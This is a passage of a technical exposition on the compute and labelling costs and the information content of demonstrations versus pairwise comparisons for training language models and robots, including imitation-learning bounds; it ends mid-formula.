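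Reinforcement learning doesn't always take more compute than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), SFT took about 17,205 GPU-hours and the released reinforcement learning run took 763, excluding tests and discarded runs. The amount of data in each stage can easily matter more than the difference in compute per trajectory.

GPUs may also spend time waiting for trajectories and rewards. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) gives a time breakdown for one method, REINFORCE++, which took 18 hours to run on 1,800 tasks with eight GPUs. Policy updates took 10.2 hours and waiting took 7.5, with some overlap between the two.

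### What labels cost

In early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid about 0.23 US cents for OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a worked solution to a school mathematics problem, and 0.11 cents for it to label a comparison. For human labels, they used published figures of 50 cents to a dollar per demonstration and 67 cents per comparison. AI comparisons cost about half as much as AI demonstrations, but human comparisons might cost between two-thirds as much as human demonstrations and a third more. The human figures come from different projects and describe fairly short text, whereas a solicitor would charge far more than a dollar to write the tenant's letter.

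Computation is cheap by comparison. Wang and colleagues put it at between 0.002 cents per example, for SFT on a model with 1 billion parameters, and 0.03 cents, for DPO on one with 8 billion. A human demonstration at 50 cents costs at least 1,600 times as much. Even a synthetic label at 0.1 cents costs three times as much as the most expensive of these training runs and 50 times as much as the cheapest. Raghavendra and colleagues report a similar training cost. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for 1.75 dollars an hour, which works out at 0.0175 cents per example. (Their paper prints 0.001 cents, apparently a slip.)

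Copying the best of eight answers needs labels too, unless an automatic test can score them. If human judgements are consistent, a knockout tournament finds the best answer in seven comparisons, which cost 4.69 dollars at 67 cents each. Ranking all eight answers takes at most 17 comparisons, or 11.39 dollars, and shows which answer is preferred in each of the 28 pairs. Comparing every pair directly would cost 18.76 dollars. At these prices, paying someone up to a dollar to write a good answer is cheaper than paying people to find one among eight.

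Comparing answers in pairs also takes many judgements when the judge is an AI. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes comparing every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 56 judgements for eight answers. Comparing one randomly chosen answer with each of the others, again in both orders, takes 14. An ordinary reward model takes eight passes, one per answer, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a reward model that scores all the answers in a single pass.

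A developer can sometimes use computation in place of labels. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that starts from a few demonstrations by one person. The model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes that each demonstration is better than those answers, so nobody has to label the comparisons. With seven demonstrations, SFT took 2 minutes and DITTO took 15, partly because sampling was slow. The extra 13 minutes are worthwhile if they replace hundreds of human judgements. In a trial with one author, matching what DITTO learned from four demonstrations took more than 500 labelled pairs.

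### When training costs more than labels

If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for 3 dollars an hour, $10^{18}$ operations cost about 2 dollars. At that rate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on one comparison between two 1,000-token answers costs just under 0.03 cents. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it costs 0.23 cents, about twice what Raghavendra and colleagues paid for a GPT-4o label. With cheap AI labels, then, computation can cost more than labelling at model sizes that many developers use. Raghavendra and colleagues kept their own models below 10 billion parameters partly so that they could ignore the cost of training.

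Training is much less likely to cost more than labelling when humans provide the labels. Even with 70 billion parameters, each trajectory would have to exceed 100,000 tokens before one training pass cost as much as a 67-cent comparison, and people would charge more than 67 cents to read two trajectories of that length. An AI judge also has to read what it judges, so longer trajectories raise the cost of both training and labelling. Using a small judge to label data for a large policy more reliably raises the cost of training relative to labelling.

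In *AgentHER* (2026), labelling cost less than training. Using AI judges to relabel 3,000 agent trajectories cost between 1.78 and 2.98 dollars. Fine-tuning on the results took 4.4 hours on eight GPUs at 1.05 dollars an hour each, or about 37 dollars. The paper reports 4.20 dollars, which doesn't match its own figures but is still more than the labelling cost.

Reinforcement learning can cost more than labelling, even when humans provide the labels. One run on a 32-billion-parameter coding agent in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) took about 16 hours on 256 GPUs, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours. At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, that is about 12,300 dollars, enough to buy about 18,000 human comparisons at 67 cents each.

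### The cost of finding a good trajectory

A successful trajectory may be one of many attempts. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, finding a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and generating each one costs $2NT$. If the developer then trains on it for $E$ passes, the search costs more than the training when

$$\frac{2NT}{p} > 6NTE, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{3E}.$$

The threshold is a success rate of one in three for a single training pass and one in nine for three passes. At a success rate of 5%, the search takes 20 attempts on average and uses $40NT$ of computation, nearly seven times as much as a single training pass. A developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success must plan for 59 attempts, since eight attempts would include a success only about a third of the time.

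If a larger model makes the attempts, the search can take more computation than SFT even when the first attempt succeeds. Generating one answer with a 70-billion-parameter model takes nearly three times as much computation as one SFT pass over that answer with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Finding a success and a failure to compare takes about as many attempts as finding a single success, since failures are common when $p$ is small. But two failures can also make a useful comparison, and that takes only two attempts. Preference-based training can therefore start on tasks where finding a demonstration would take very many attempts, provided a judge can rank failures reliably.

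Finding good trajectories for coding agents can take a lot of computation. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) ran a teacher model through four rounds of attempts at a pool of coding tasks and kept the shortest successful attempt at each task. Each round took about 68 GPU-hours, for a total of about 272. *SWE-Trail* (2026) used earlier attempts to help collect 1,500 trajectories, which took 1.9 billion tokens, or about 1.3 million per trajectory. Each trajectory took almost ten minutes on average.

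An operation count omits the time spent waiting. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured an average of 18 steps per coding trajectory, with a delay of 6.3 seconds for each call to the software environment and 41 seconds to check the result. At one call per step, the model may be idle for over two and a half minutes per trajectory. The study also multiplies costs by $1/(1-f)$, the same as $1/p$, to allow for failed runs, where $f$ is the fraction that fail. For coding tasks $f$ was 0.19, which adds 23%.

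Training on agent trajectories also takes a lot of computation relative to the number of tokens imitated. The 8,428 trajectories in one dataset used by *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) contain 190.5 million tokens, but the model learns to reproduce only 39.7 million of them. The rest, such as instructions and tool output, provide context but still count towards the $T$ in $6NT$.

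Even so, finding good trajectories can cost far more than training on them. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent 576,000 dollars on sampling and filtering coding trajectories and kept about 13,000, at 44 dollars each. Including the 891,000 dollars they had spent building the 45,320 software environments in which the agent worked, the total was 113 dollars per trajectory. A model attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept successful attempts only from tasks it solved once or twice, discarding successes on tasks that were too easy.

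They then trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on these trajectories, making five passes and cutting off each trajectory at 128,000 tokens. By the $6NT$ rule, at the GPU speed and price assumed above, training the larger model cost at most about 60 cents per trajectory. The computation for attention might double that to a little over a dollar, compared with 44 dollars for finding the trajectory. Training on comparisons instead would cost perhaps 3 dollars per pair. The developer wouldn't have to search for the rejected trajectories, because every task the model solved once or twice in four attempts also produced two or three failures.

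## How much information is in one demonstration and in one comparison?

A 1,000-token letter from a solicitor contains roughly 1,000 bits of information that a language model couldn't have predicted, while the label on a comparison contains at most one. This count overstates the advantage of demonstrations, because many of the bits in the letter have nothing to do with what makes it good. The count also depends on who wrote the demonstration. If the model wrote eight answers and a person picked one, the choice contains three bits, however long the answer is. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that one demonstration saved a simulated robot between 10 and 25 comparisons, which is useful but far fewer than the 1,000 that counting bits would suggest.

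### Bits and surprisal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Less likely outcomes carry more information. The surprisal of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, 6.6 bits for 1/100 and 0.15 bits for 0.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

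The SFT loss is this same sum with natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits. A developer can therefore read off a demonstration's surprisal from its loss the first time the model trains on it. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives about 1 bit per token as the usual figure for language-model datasets, which would be 1,000 bits for a 1,000-token letter. The bits are spread unevenly, so the name of a statute might add 20 bits and "Yours faithfully" almost none.

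The total depends on the model as well as the text. A second letter from the same template adds much less than the first, just as Pomerleau's network had little to learn from another hundred metres of straight road. Thinking Machines point out that the total measures the information a model needs to memorise the text, which is more than it needs to learn what is useful for other prompts.

### What a label is worth when people make mistakes

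A comparison label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. It carries the full bit only if the learner had no idea which answer would win. If the learner was already 90% sure of the winner, an error-free label carries 0.47 bits on average.

Mistakes reduce this further. When the learner starts with no idea and the labeller is right with probability $q$, the label carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

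bits. That is 0.53 bits for a labeller who is right 90% of the time, 0.19 at 75% and 0.03 at 60%. At 75%, a developer would need more than five labels to collect one bit and about 5,300 to collect 1,000.

The rate at which labellers agree differs from their accuracy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 84% of the time, and a label carried 0.36 bits. But mistakes tend to cluster on close calls. Suppose everyone labels half the pairs correctly because they are obvious, and labels the other half at random because they are so close. Overall accuracy is then 75%, but the labels carry 0.5 bits on average if the learner can tell the obvious pairs from the close ones.

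Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured the effect of wrong labels by deliberately flipping some. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, although the predictions drifted towards 50–50. The worst combination kept 79%. Since guessing scores 50%, a reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would lose about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing if it kept only 79% of that accuracy, because it would fall to about 55%.

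Flipping 30% of perfect labels destroys 88% of their information, so most of these datasets must have held far more information than the reward models needed. Other results in the study fit this. For example, reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from one dataset scored higher on a benchmark than those trained on 140,000 from another. A developer with 200 comparisons has no such surplus, so wrong labels are likely to do more damage.

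### Choosing among the policy's own answers

When the policy writes eight answers to one prompt, each answer may have a surprisal of 1,000 bits, but those bits come from the random numbers used in sampling and hold no information about what anybody wants. Only the judge's choice provides that information, and the amount depends on how many choices were possible.

| What the judge reports | Possible reports | Bits |
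|---|---|---|
| The better of two answers | 2 | 1 |
| The best of eight | 8 | 3 |
| The best and the worst of eight | 56 | 5.8 |
| A full ranking of eight | 40,320 | 15.3 |

These figures assume a perfect judge and a learner with no prior expectations. The 28 pairs among eight answers overlap, so together they hold 15.3 bits rather than 28. Going from eight answers to 16 adds only one bit to the choice of the best. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, likewise finds that information grows with the logarithm of the group's size, and that filtering a policy's own attempts yields only a fixed amount of information per attempt.

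Copying the winner wastes some of even this small amount. The seven results of a knockout tournament among the eight answers carry 7 bits, one for each match, but the winner's identity accounts for only 3 of them. SFT then trains on the winner without showing the model the answers it beat. By the *BOND* formula given earlier, an answer that beats a fraction $p$ of the others is $8p^7$ times as likely to appear as the winner. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the possible winners gives

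$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 e \approx 1.7 \text{ bits},$$

which is the most that the winning text alone can reveal about the reward. Training on the seven pairs from the tournament keeps all seven results, and the labels cost the same.

Text from an outside author also carries information, because the author chose the words for a purpose. If two solicitors each write a letter and a judge picks the better one, the label still carries at most 1 bit, but the letters contain about 2,000 bits. Whether the learner absorbs any of that depends on the loss. A reward model is trained to predict only the label, not the text. DPO changes the probabilities of the words, so the policy can learn phrases from the letters as well as the judge's preference.

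DITTO, the method of Shaikh and colleagues, is an extreme case because it labels the demonstration as the winner of every comparison. The label is known in advance, so it carries no information. The advantage of four demonstrations over 500 labelled pairs therefore came entirely from the demonstrator's text.

### The argument that supervised data is richer

Thinking Machines estimates that supervised learning supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods supply about one bit per trajectory. They reason from the REINFORCE update, which is the SFT direction for a sampled answer multiplied by the advantage, which measures how far the answer's reward was above or below average. The policy wrote the answer, so the direction depends only on the policy and chance, and any information about what makes an answer good must come through the advantage. If the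 advantage can take $B$ different values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the reward, which is one bit when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

They used this to predict that LoRA, which trains small added matrices, should have ample room for what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies at most 320,000 bits, the same number as 320 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens. The smallest version of LoRA for this model has 3 million parameters. LoRA did match full fine-tuning in their reinforcement learning experiments.

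The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, compares how much information a model can gain per token of computation. It estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, where a model learns to predict ordinary text. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it receives one right-or-wrong reward, and an agent may write a million, so reinforcement learning supplies between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a bit per token. These figures are upper limits. A model may learn much less, and some text on the internet is hardly worth learning. Partial credit could raise the limit for rewards.

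Both arguments concern rewards, but the same ceiling applies to comparisons. A thousand comparisons hold at most 1,000 bits of judgement, however long a developer runs reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to them. Comparisons also yield little information per token, since each bit takes two trajectories.

The arguments apply less well to hard tasks. If a policy finds the one correct answer to a problem 1% of the time, a demonstration of that answer carries 6.6 bits. A right-or-wrong reward on the policy's own attempt carries 0.08 bits on average, because the attempt is almost certain to fail. A comparison between two failed attempts can still carry a full bit if the judge can tell which came closer.

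The proof about the multiplier also doesn't apply when the policy didn't write the text. An expert chooses words based on what makes a good answer, so the direction of the update contains information about the reward, and the limit of one bit per trajectory no longer holds.

InstructGPT shows that these totals predict results poorly. A perfect ranking of four answers carries 4.6 bits and a ranking of nine carries 18.5, so the contractors' rankings for 33,207 prompts held between about 150,000 and 610,000 bits. At 1 bit per token, the demonstrations for 12,725 prompts would have held more than 610,000 bits if they averaged only 50 tokens. Yet using the rankings clearly improved a model that had already been trained on the demonstrations.

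### The reply that most of those bits are irrelevant

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that the extra bits in supervised data can be a handicap. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to treat every token as equally worth learning. In reinforcement learning with $k$ attempts per prompt, the rewards supply at most $k$ bits, but those bits are about success. Over many attempts, features that lead to success keep earning reward, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out.

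They tested the idea with their method, TinyLoRA, which leaves the model almost no room to store new information. It adjusts the whole network through a handful of trained numbers that scale fixed random matrices shared across many layers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, either by SFT on worked answers or by reinforcement learning with four attempts per problem and a reward for the exact answer. They made three passes over the problems, tried a range of learning rates for each number of trained parameters, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

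| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is about a fifth of the raw information in one 1,000-token letter, yet training them raised performance by 15 percentage points. This is strong evidence that a model can improve a great deal at a task while absorbing very little information.

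This result is weaker evidence about how much data a learner needs, because Morris and colleagues limited the storage but supplied plenty of data. Reinforcement learning used 90,000 attempts, each with its own reward, to find those 208 bits. A developer with few examples and an ordinary network is limited by data rather than storage.

The model was also unusually easy to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may already have been able to do the mathematics and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers, and that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. The Qwen model's starting score is also uncertain. In a different set-up in the same paper, it scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, a gain of only 3.6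 points.

The theoretical argument assumes, for simplicity, that the demonstrations are the policy's own successful answers, but the SFT runs used answers from other sources. The paper notes that results may differ for a model trained on its own outputs. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model on its own answers, plain SFT did about as well as DPO, so the irrelevant detail in those answers did not obviously harm SFT.

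### An expert's letter

The number of relevant bits among the 1,000 in a solicitor's letter depends on what the model still has to learn. If it already knows the law and only needs to be firmer, most of those bits are incidental. The greeting, the order of the paragraphs and the choice of "demand" over "request" all take up bits, whereas a judge could convey "be firmer" with a few comparisons between the model's own drafts.

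It fails if the letter depends on a statute that the model would cite only once in a million drafts. One demonstration letter supplies the citation, which is worth about 20 bits, but a judge comparing the model's drafts would need about a million of them before one contained the citation.

Wu and colleagues' results with DFT, which largely ignores surprising tokens, suggest that these tokens are incidental in some tasks and informative in others. DFT beat SFT on mathematics, as we would expect if the surprising tokens there were mostly incidental, but it lost to SFT on Natural Questions, where the surprising token is often the fact the model needs to learn.

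One letter isn't enough to distinguish the surprising tokens that the task requires from those that reflect the solicitor's style. Ten letters from different solicitors make the difference clearer, because all ten will cite the statute and few will share a greeting. SFT then pushes the citation towards certainty and spreads probability over the greetings. So the first demonstration may contain the most new bits, while the next few help the model use them.

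### A choice among all possible trajectories

Counting the bits in the text says nothing about which are useful. An alternative is to count how far each example narrows down what the person might want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this by treating demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of act. In both, a person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and is more likely to pick options with a higher reward:

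$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

$\lambda$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. In a comparison, the person chooses between two options, and the formula with $\lambda = 1$ is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the person chooses from all the trajectories they could have produced.

If a person always picks the best available trajectory, a comparison shows that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as one other, while a demonstration shows that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as all the others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can reach a goal by walking over a rug or around it. Preferring the route around the rug rules out every reward that favours walking on it. Both routes end at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about whether reaching the goal matters.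 A demonstration of the route around the rug also rules out rewards that make the goal undesirable, because the demonstrator could have gone somewhere else.

This extra information depends on a guess about what the demonstrator could have done. A person steering a robot arm with a keyboard may produce a jerky path because the controls allow nothing better, and a learner that assumes the person could have chosen any path will infer that they prefer jerky movement. Jeon and colleagues call this the main risk. In a comparison, the learner doesn't have to guess the alternatives because both options are on the screen.

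The formula also implies that a demonstrator must choose much more carefully than a judge to pick the best option reliably. If one option's reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, someone who picks it 73% of the time over a single alternative would pick it only 0.3% of the time from 1,000 options. The learner can treat a demonstration as the best possible option only if the demonstrator is very reliable or the best option has a much higher reward than the rest.

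Jeon and colleagues simulated perfect demonstrations and comparisons in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, where the reward depended on three unknown weights. For each of 50 true rewards, the software asked 10 questions, choosing each to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates quickly and then stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further, and a mixture combined the speed of demonstrations with the precision of comparisons. The software tended to request demonstrations early and comparisons later.

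Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, ran a similar test with questions drawn at random. In a small maze with two unknown weights, they measured what fraction of all possible rewards remained after 1 to 20 demonstrations or comparisons, averaging over 100 draws. A comparison that leaves half the rewards supplies 1 bit, and a demonstration that leaves a sixteenth supplies 4 bits. A single demonstration left only a very small fraction, and later ones reduced it little further. The first few comparisons left a much larger fraction, but after 15 to 20 it was nearly as small as with demonstrations.

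Larian and colleagues prove that a complete set of comparisons leaves fewer possible rewards than a complete set of demonstrations, except in degenerate cases. Every demonstration shows something optimal, so no number of them can show which of two poor trajectories is worse. That matters only when the policy can't take the best option, as when the only parking spaces left are all awkward. With few examples, however, demonstrations kept the advantage, and comparisons did not overtake them within the 20 examples tested.

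Both studies used inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then plans for that reward. SFT skips this step and trains the policy to copy the actions. Training on the solicitor's letter this way doesn't take into account the other letters the solicitor decided against. These results therefore show what a demonstration could teach a learner that infers the reward behind it, and plain imitation may learn less.

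### Demonstrations first, then well-chosen comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues turned the same pattern into a method called DemPref. The robot uses one or more demonstrations to assign a rough probability to every possible set of reward weights. It then chooses pairs of trajectories, asks the person which one in each pair they prefer, and updates the probabilities after each answer.

It chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain:

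$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and $w$ stands for the reward weights, which describe what the person wants. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if $w$ were known exactly. Suppose the robot assigns each answer a probability of 50%. If the person is certain to choose correctly, the gain is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the person will choose correctly 75% of the time, the gain is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits, as in the earlier calculation. If the person will choose at random, the gain is zero.

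An older method, volume removal, picks pairs for which the robot can't predict the person's answer, whether or not the person can give one. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical trajectories count as an ideal question under this rule. Their example is a car asking its passenger whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In four simulated tasks, the robot learned faster when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal. In user studies with 15 people in simulation and 12 with a real robot arm, people also found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

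It matters which pairs are compared, because random pairs often don't differ in any important way. In one environment that Larian and colleagues used, the learner mainly had to learn to avoid lava. Randomly chosen pairs rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so the learner gained little from many of the comparisons.

DemPref collects demonstrations first because they help the robot choose its questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected, but a question chosen after seeing it can target whatever remains unclear. Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this order is never worse than the reverse. The proof holds for a single question, but for a series it needs an extra assumption, because the robot picks each question for its immediate value and the best next question doesn't always begin the best series.

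Bıyık and colleagues simulated a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot arm, using volume removal to choose the comparisons. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one with the lander and early on in the driving task, but worse with the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give and poor ones led the robot towards the wrong reward.

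They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In simulation the two methods had worked about equally well, so four extra demonstrations were worth roughly 15 comparisons. With the real arm, however, participants judged that the robot trained on the mixture did the task better, and said they would rather use that system again. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and some of the robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that they didn't reach for the goal. Participants didn't find the mixture any easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison.

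One demonstration was worth a few comparisons in the user study's design, 10 to 25 in the simulations and more than 125 in the DITTO trial. These figures differ partly because some learners had more to learn than others. The simulated robots had to find only three or four weights. Choosing one of ten levels for each of four weights takes about 13 bits, so even a perfect demonstration couldn't have taught them much more than that about the reward. DITTO was learning one person's way of writing, which takes more than four numbers to describe. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given standard also depends on how it uses them.

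## What do the theorems say about how much data is needed?

No general theorem guarantees much from one demonstration or one comparison. Even when the learner only has to choose between two policies, the best general bound for imitation doesn't rule out total failure with fewer than 36 demonstrations. The theorems are more useful for showing what determines how much data is needed. For imitation, the amount depends on how many policies the learner has to choose among and whether any of them matches the demonstrator. For comparisons, it depends on the range of the rewards and on how well the compared trajectories cover those the final policy will produce.

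Such a bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05. It applies even to the hardest problem that satisfies its assumptions, so a typical problem may need much less data.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a network has learned to steer from a driver's examples, and errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the positions that the driver encounters. Its first error can take the car somewhere the driver never went, and with no examples to follow, it may err at every step after that. An error at the first of $T$ steps can spoil all $T$, an error at the second can spoil $T-1$, and so on. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected number of errors is at most

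$$\epsilon\left(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\right) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, this allows about 5 errors in 100 steps and 500 in 1,000. If errors didn't lead to more errors, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from imitation can grow with the square of the trajectory's length. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early remedy for this compounding of errors.

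To convert this into a number of demonstrations, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can choose from, $|\Pi|$ the size of that set, $R$ the highest possible total reward, and $J(\pi)$ the average reward of a policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the traditional bound for a learner that minimises its mistakes on $n$ demonstrations. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the trained one, then up to a constant factor

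$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,T\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$, and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss small grows with $T^2$. With one demonstration, the right-hand side is larger than $R$. No policy can lose more than $R$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee in this case.

### When imitation avoids compounding

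The loss used in SFT does better than counting mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner minimising it satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the trajectory's length. The SFT loss covers the whole demonstration, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete runs, and the chance that a run contains any disagreement with the demonstrator shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This chance is the same whether the policy or the demonstrator chooses the actions, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. A run with no disagreement earns the demonstrator's reward, and a run with any disagreement loses at most $R$, however long it is.

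The theorem assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, and that training finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest loss. Its bound can also depend on the trajectory length $T$ through $|\Pi|$. A transformer uses the same parameters for every token, so $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $T$. If a policy had separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and with rewards at every step the quadratic growth would return.

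In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, imitators fell no further behind the expert as runs got longer. They did fall further behind in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. The imitators had the same architecture as the experts, which ensured that they could represent the expert's behaviour, but nobody can ensure this when a network imitates a person.

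A common remedy for compounding errors is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. In the worst case, this can't improve on the bound above for policies that share parameters across steps. But it can help a great deal with particular problems. For example, if the expert's first move is hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct, the learner can ignore the first move and learn the correction.

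### What one demonstration guarantees

With one demonstration, two candidate policies and $\delta$ at 0.05, the improved bound is $8R\log 80$, or about $35R$. This guarantees nothing either. Larger sets of policies need more demonstrations:

| Candidate policies | Demonstrations before the bound falls below $R$ | Before it falls to $R/10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 351 |
| 1 million | 141 | 1,401 |
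| Every setting of 13 parameters of 16 bits | 1,183 | 11,830 |
| Every setting of 8 billion parameters of 16 bits | 710 billion | 7.1 trillion |

The third row corresponds to the work of Morris and colleagues, who improved a model's mathematics by training 13 parameters. The last row corresponds to ordinary full fine-tuning. Its prediction is absurd, since developers get useful results from a few thousand demonstrations.

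A single demonstration can still be too little data. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which any imitation algorithm loses, on average, at least a constant times $T/n$. For example, imagine two candidate driving policies that behave identically on dry roads and differently on snow, in a place where it snows on half of all days. Half the time, the one demonstration includes no snow. The learner then guesses wrongly half the time, and the next drive is snowy half the time. If a wrong guess forfeits the whole reward on a snowy day, the learner loses an eighth of the reward on average. If it snows on only one day in 20, there is a 36% chance that even 20 demonstrations include no snow.

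One demonstration is enough when the prompt and the environment's response to each action never vary. A language model's environment only adds each token to the text, so a model that has memorised the solicitor's letter earns that letter's reward every time it receives the same prompt. The demonstration can't guarantee a good letter for another tenant, because that depends on how the network generalises.

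### When the demonstrator varies or can't be copied

Most people don't act identically every time. For a demonstrator who makes random choices, Foster and colleagues' bound gains a term proportional to

$$\sigma_{\pi^*}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_{\pi^*}$ measures how much those choices affect the reward. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas halving the earlier bound takes twice as many. In the worst case the number needed again grows with $T^2$, and no imitation algorithm can avoid that. But harmless variety costs nothing here. If solicitors vary only their greetings and the greeting doesn't affect the reward, $\sigma_{\pi^*}$ is zero.

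When the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy, the traditional bound includes a term that more demonstrations don't reduce. If the best policy in $\Pi$ errs on 0.1% of steps, that term is $0.001\,RT$, which equals $R$ at 1,000 steps. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that this mismatch is common in robotics, where a robot's sensors or body may differ from those of the person it copies. Since the robot can't avoid every mistake, it needs to try things out to learn which ones are serious.

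### Matching the demonstrator and going beyond

All these imitation bounds limit how far the policy can fall short of the demonstrator, who may perform poorly. As the number of demonstrations grows, the bound on this shortfall approaches zero, so the theorems guarantee at most that the policy will match the demonstrator. If the demonstrator earns 70% of the possible reward, even unlimited demonstrations guarantee only 70%. The policy might do better, for example by not copying the demonstrator's occasional mistakes.

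Comparisons can identify a better trajectory than any in the data. Suppose a judge prefers both a firm but muddled letter and a clear but timid letter to one that is timid and muddled. If the benefits of firmness and clarity add, a letter that is both firm and clear must be better than all three, although the judge has never seen one. Imitating any of the three letters would not produce it.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a small simulation in *The Importance of Online Data*. They described each of 100 possible answers by 16 features, made the reward a weighted sum of those features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the best answer more likely, even as the preferred answers in the data became less likely.

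In another simulation, with 500 answers, Song and colleagues removed the features, so that learning about one answer gave no information about the others. DPO still moved probability to answers outside the data, but regardless of their quality. Outperforming the best trajectory therefore depends on the learner generalising correctly from its comparisons.

### How fast comparisons reveal the reward

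Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons. If no reward is larger than $B$ in size, then, leaving out a small correction term,

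$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}},$$

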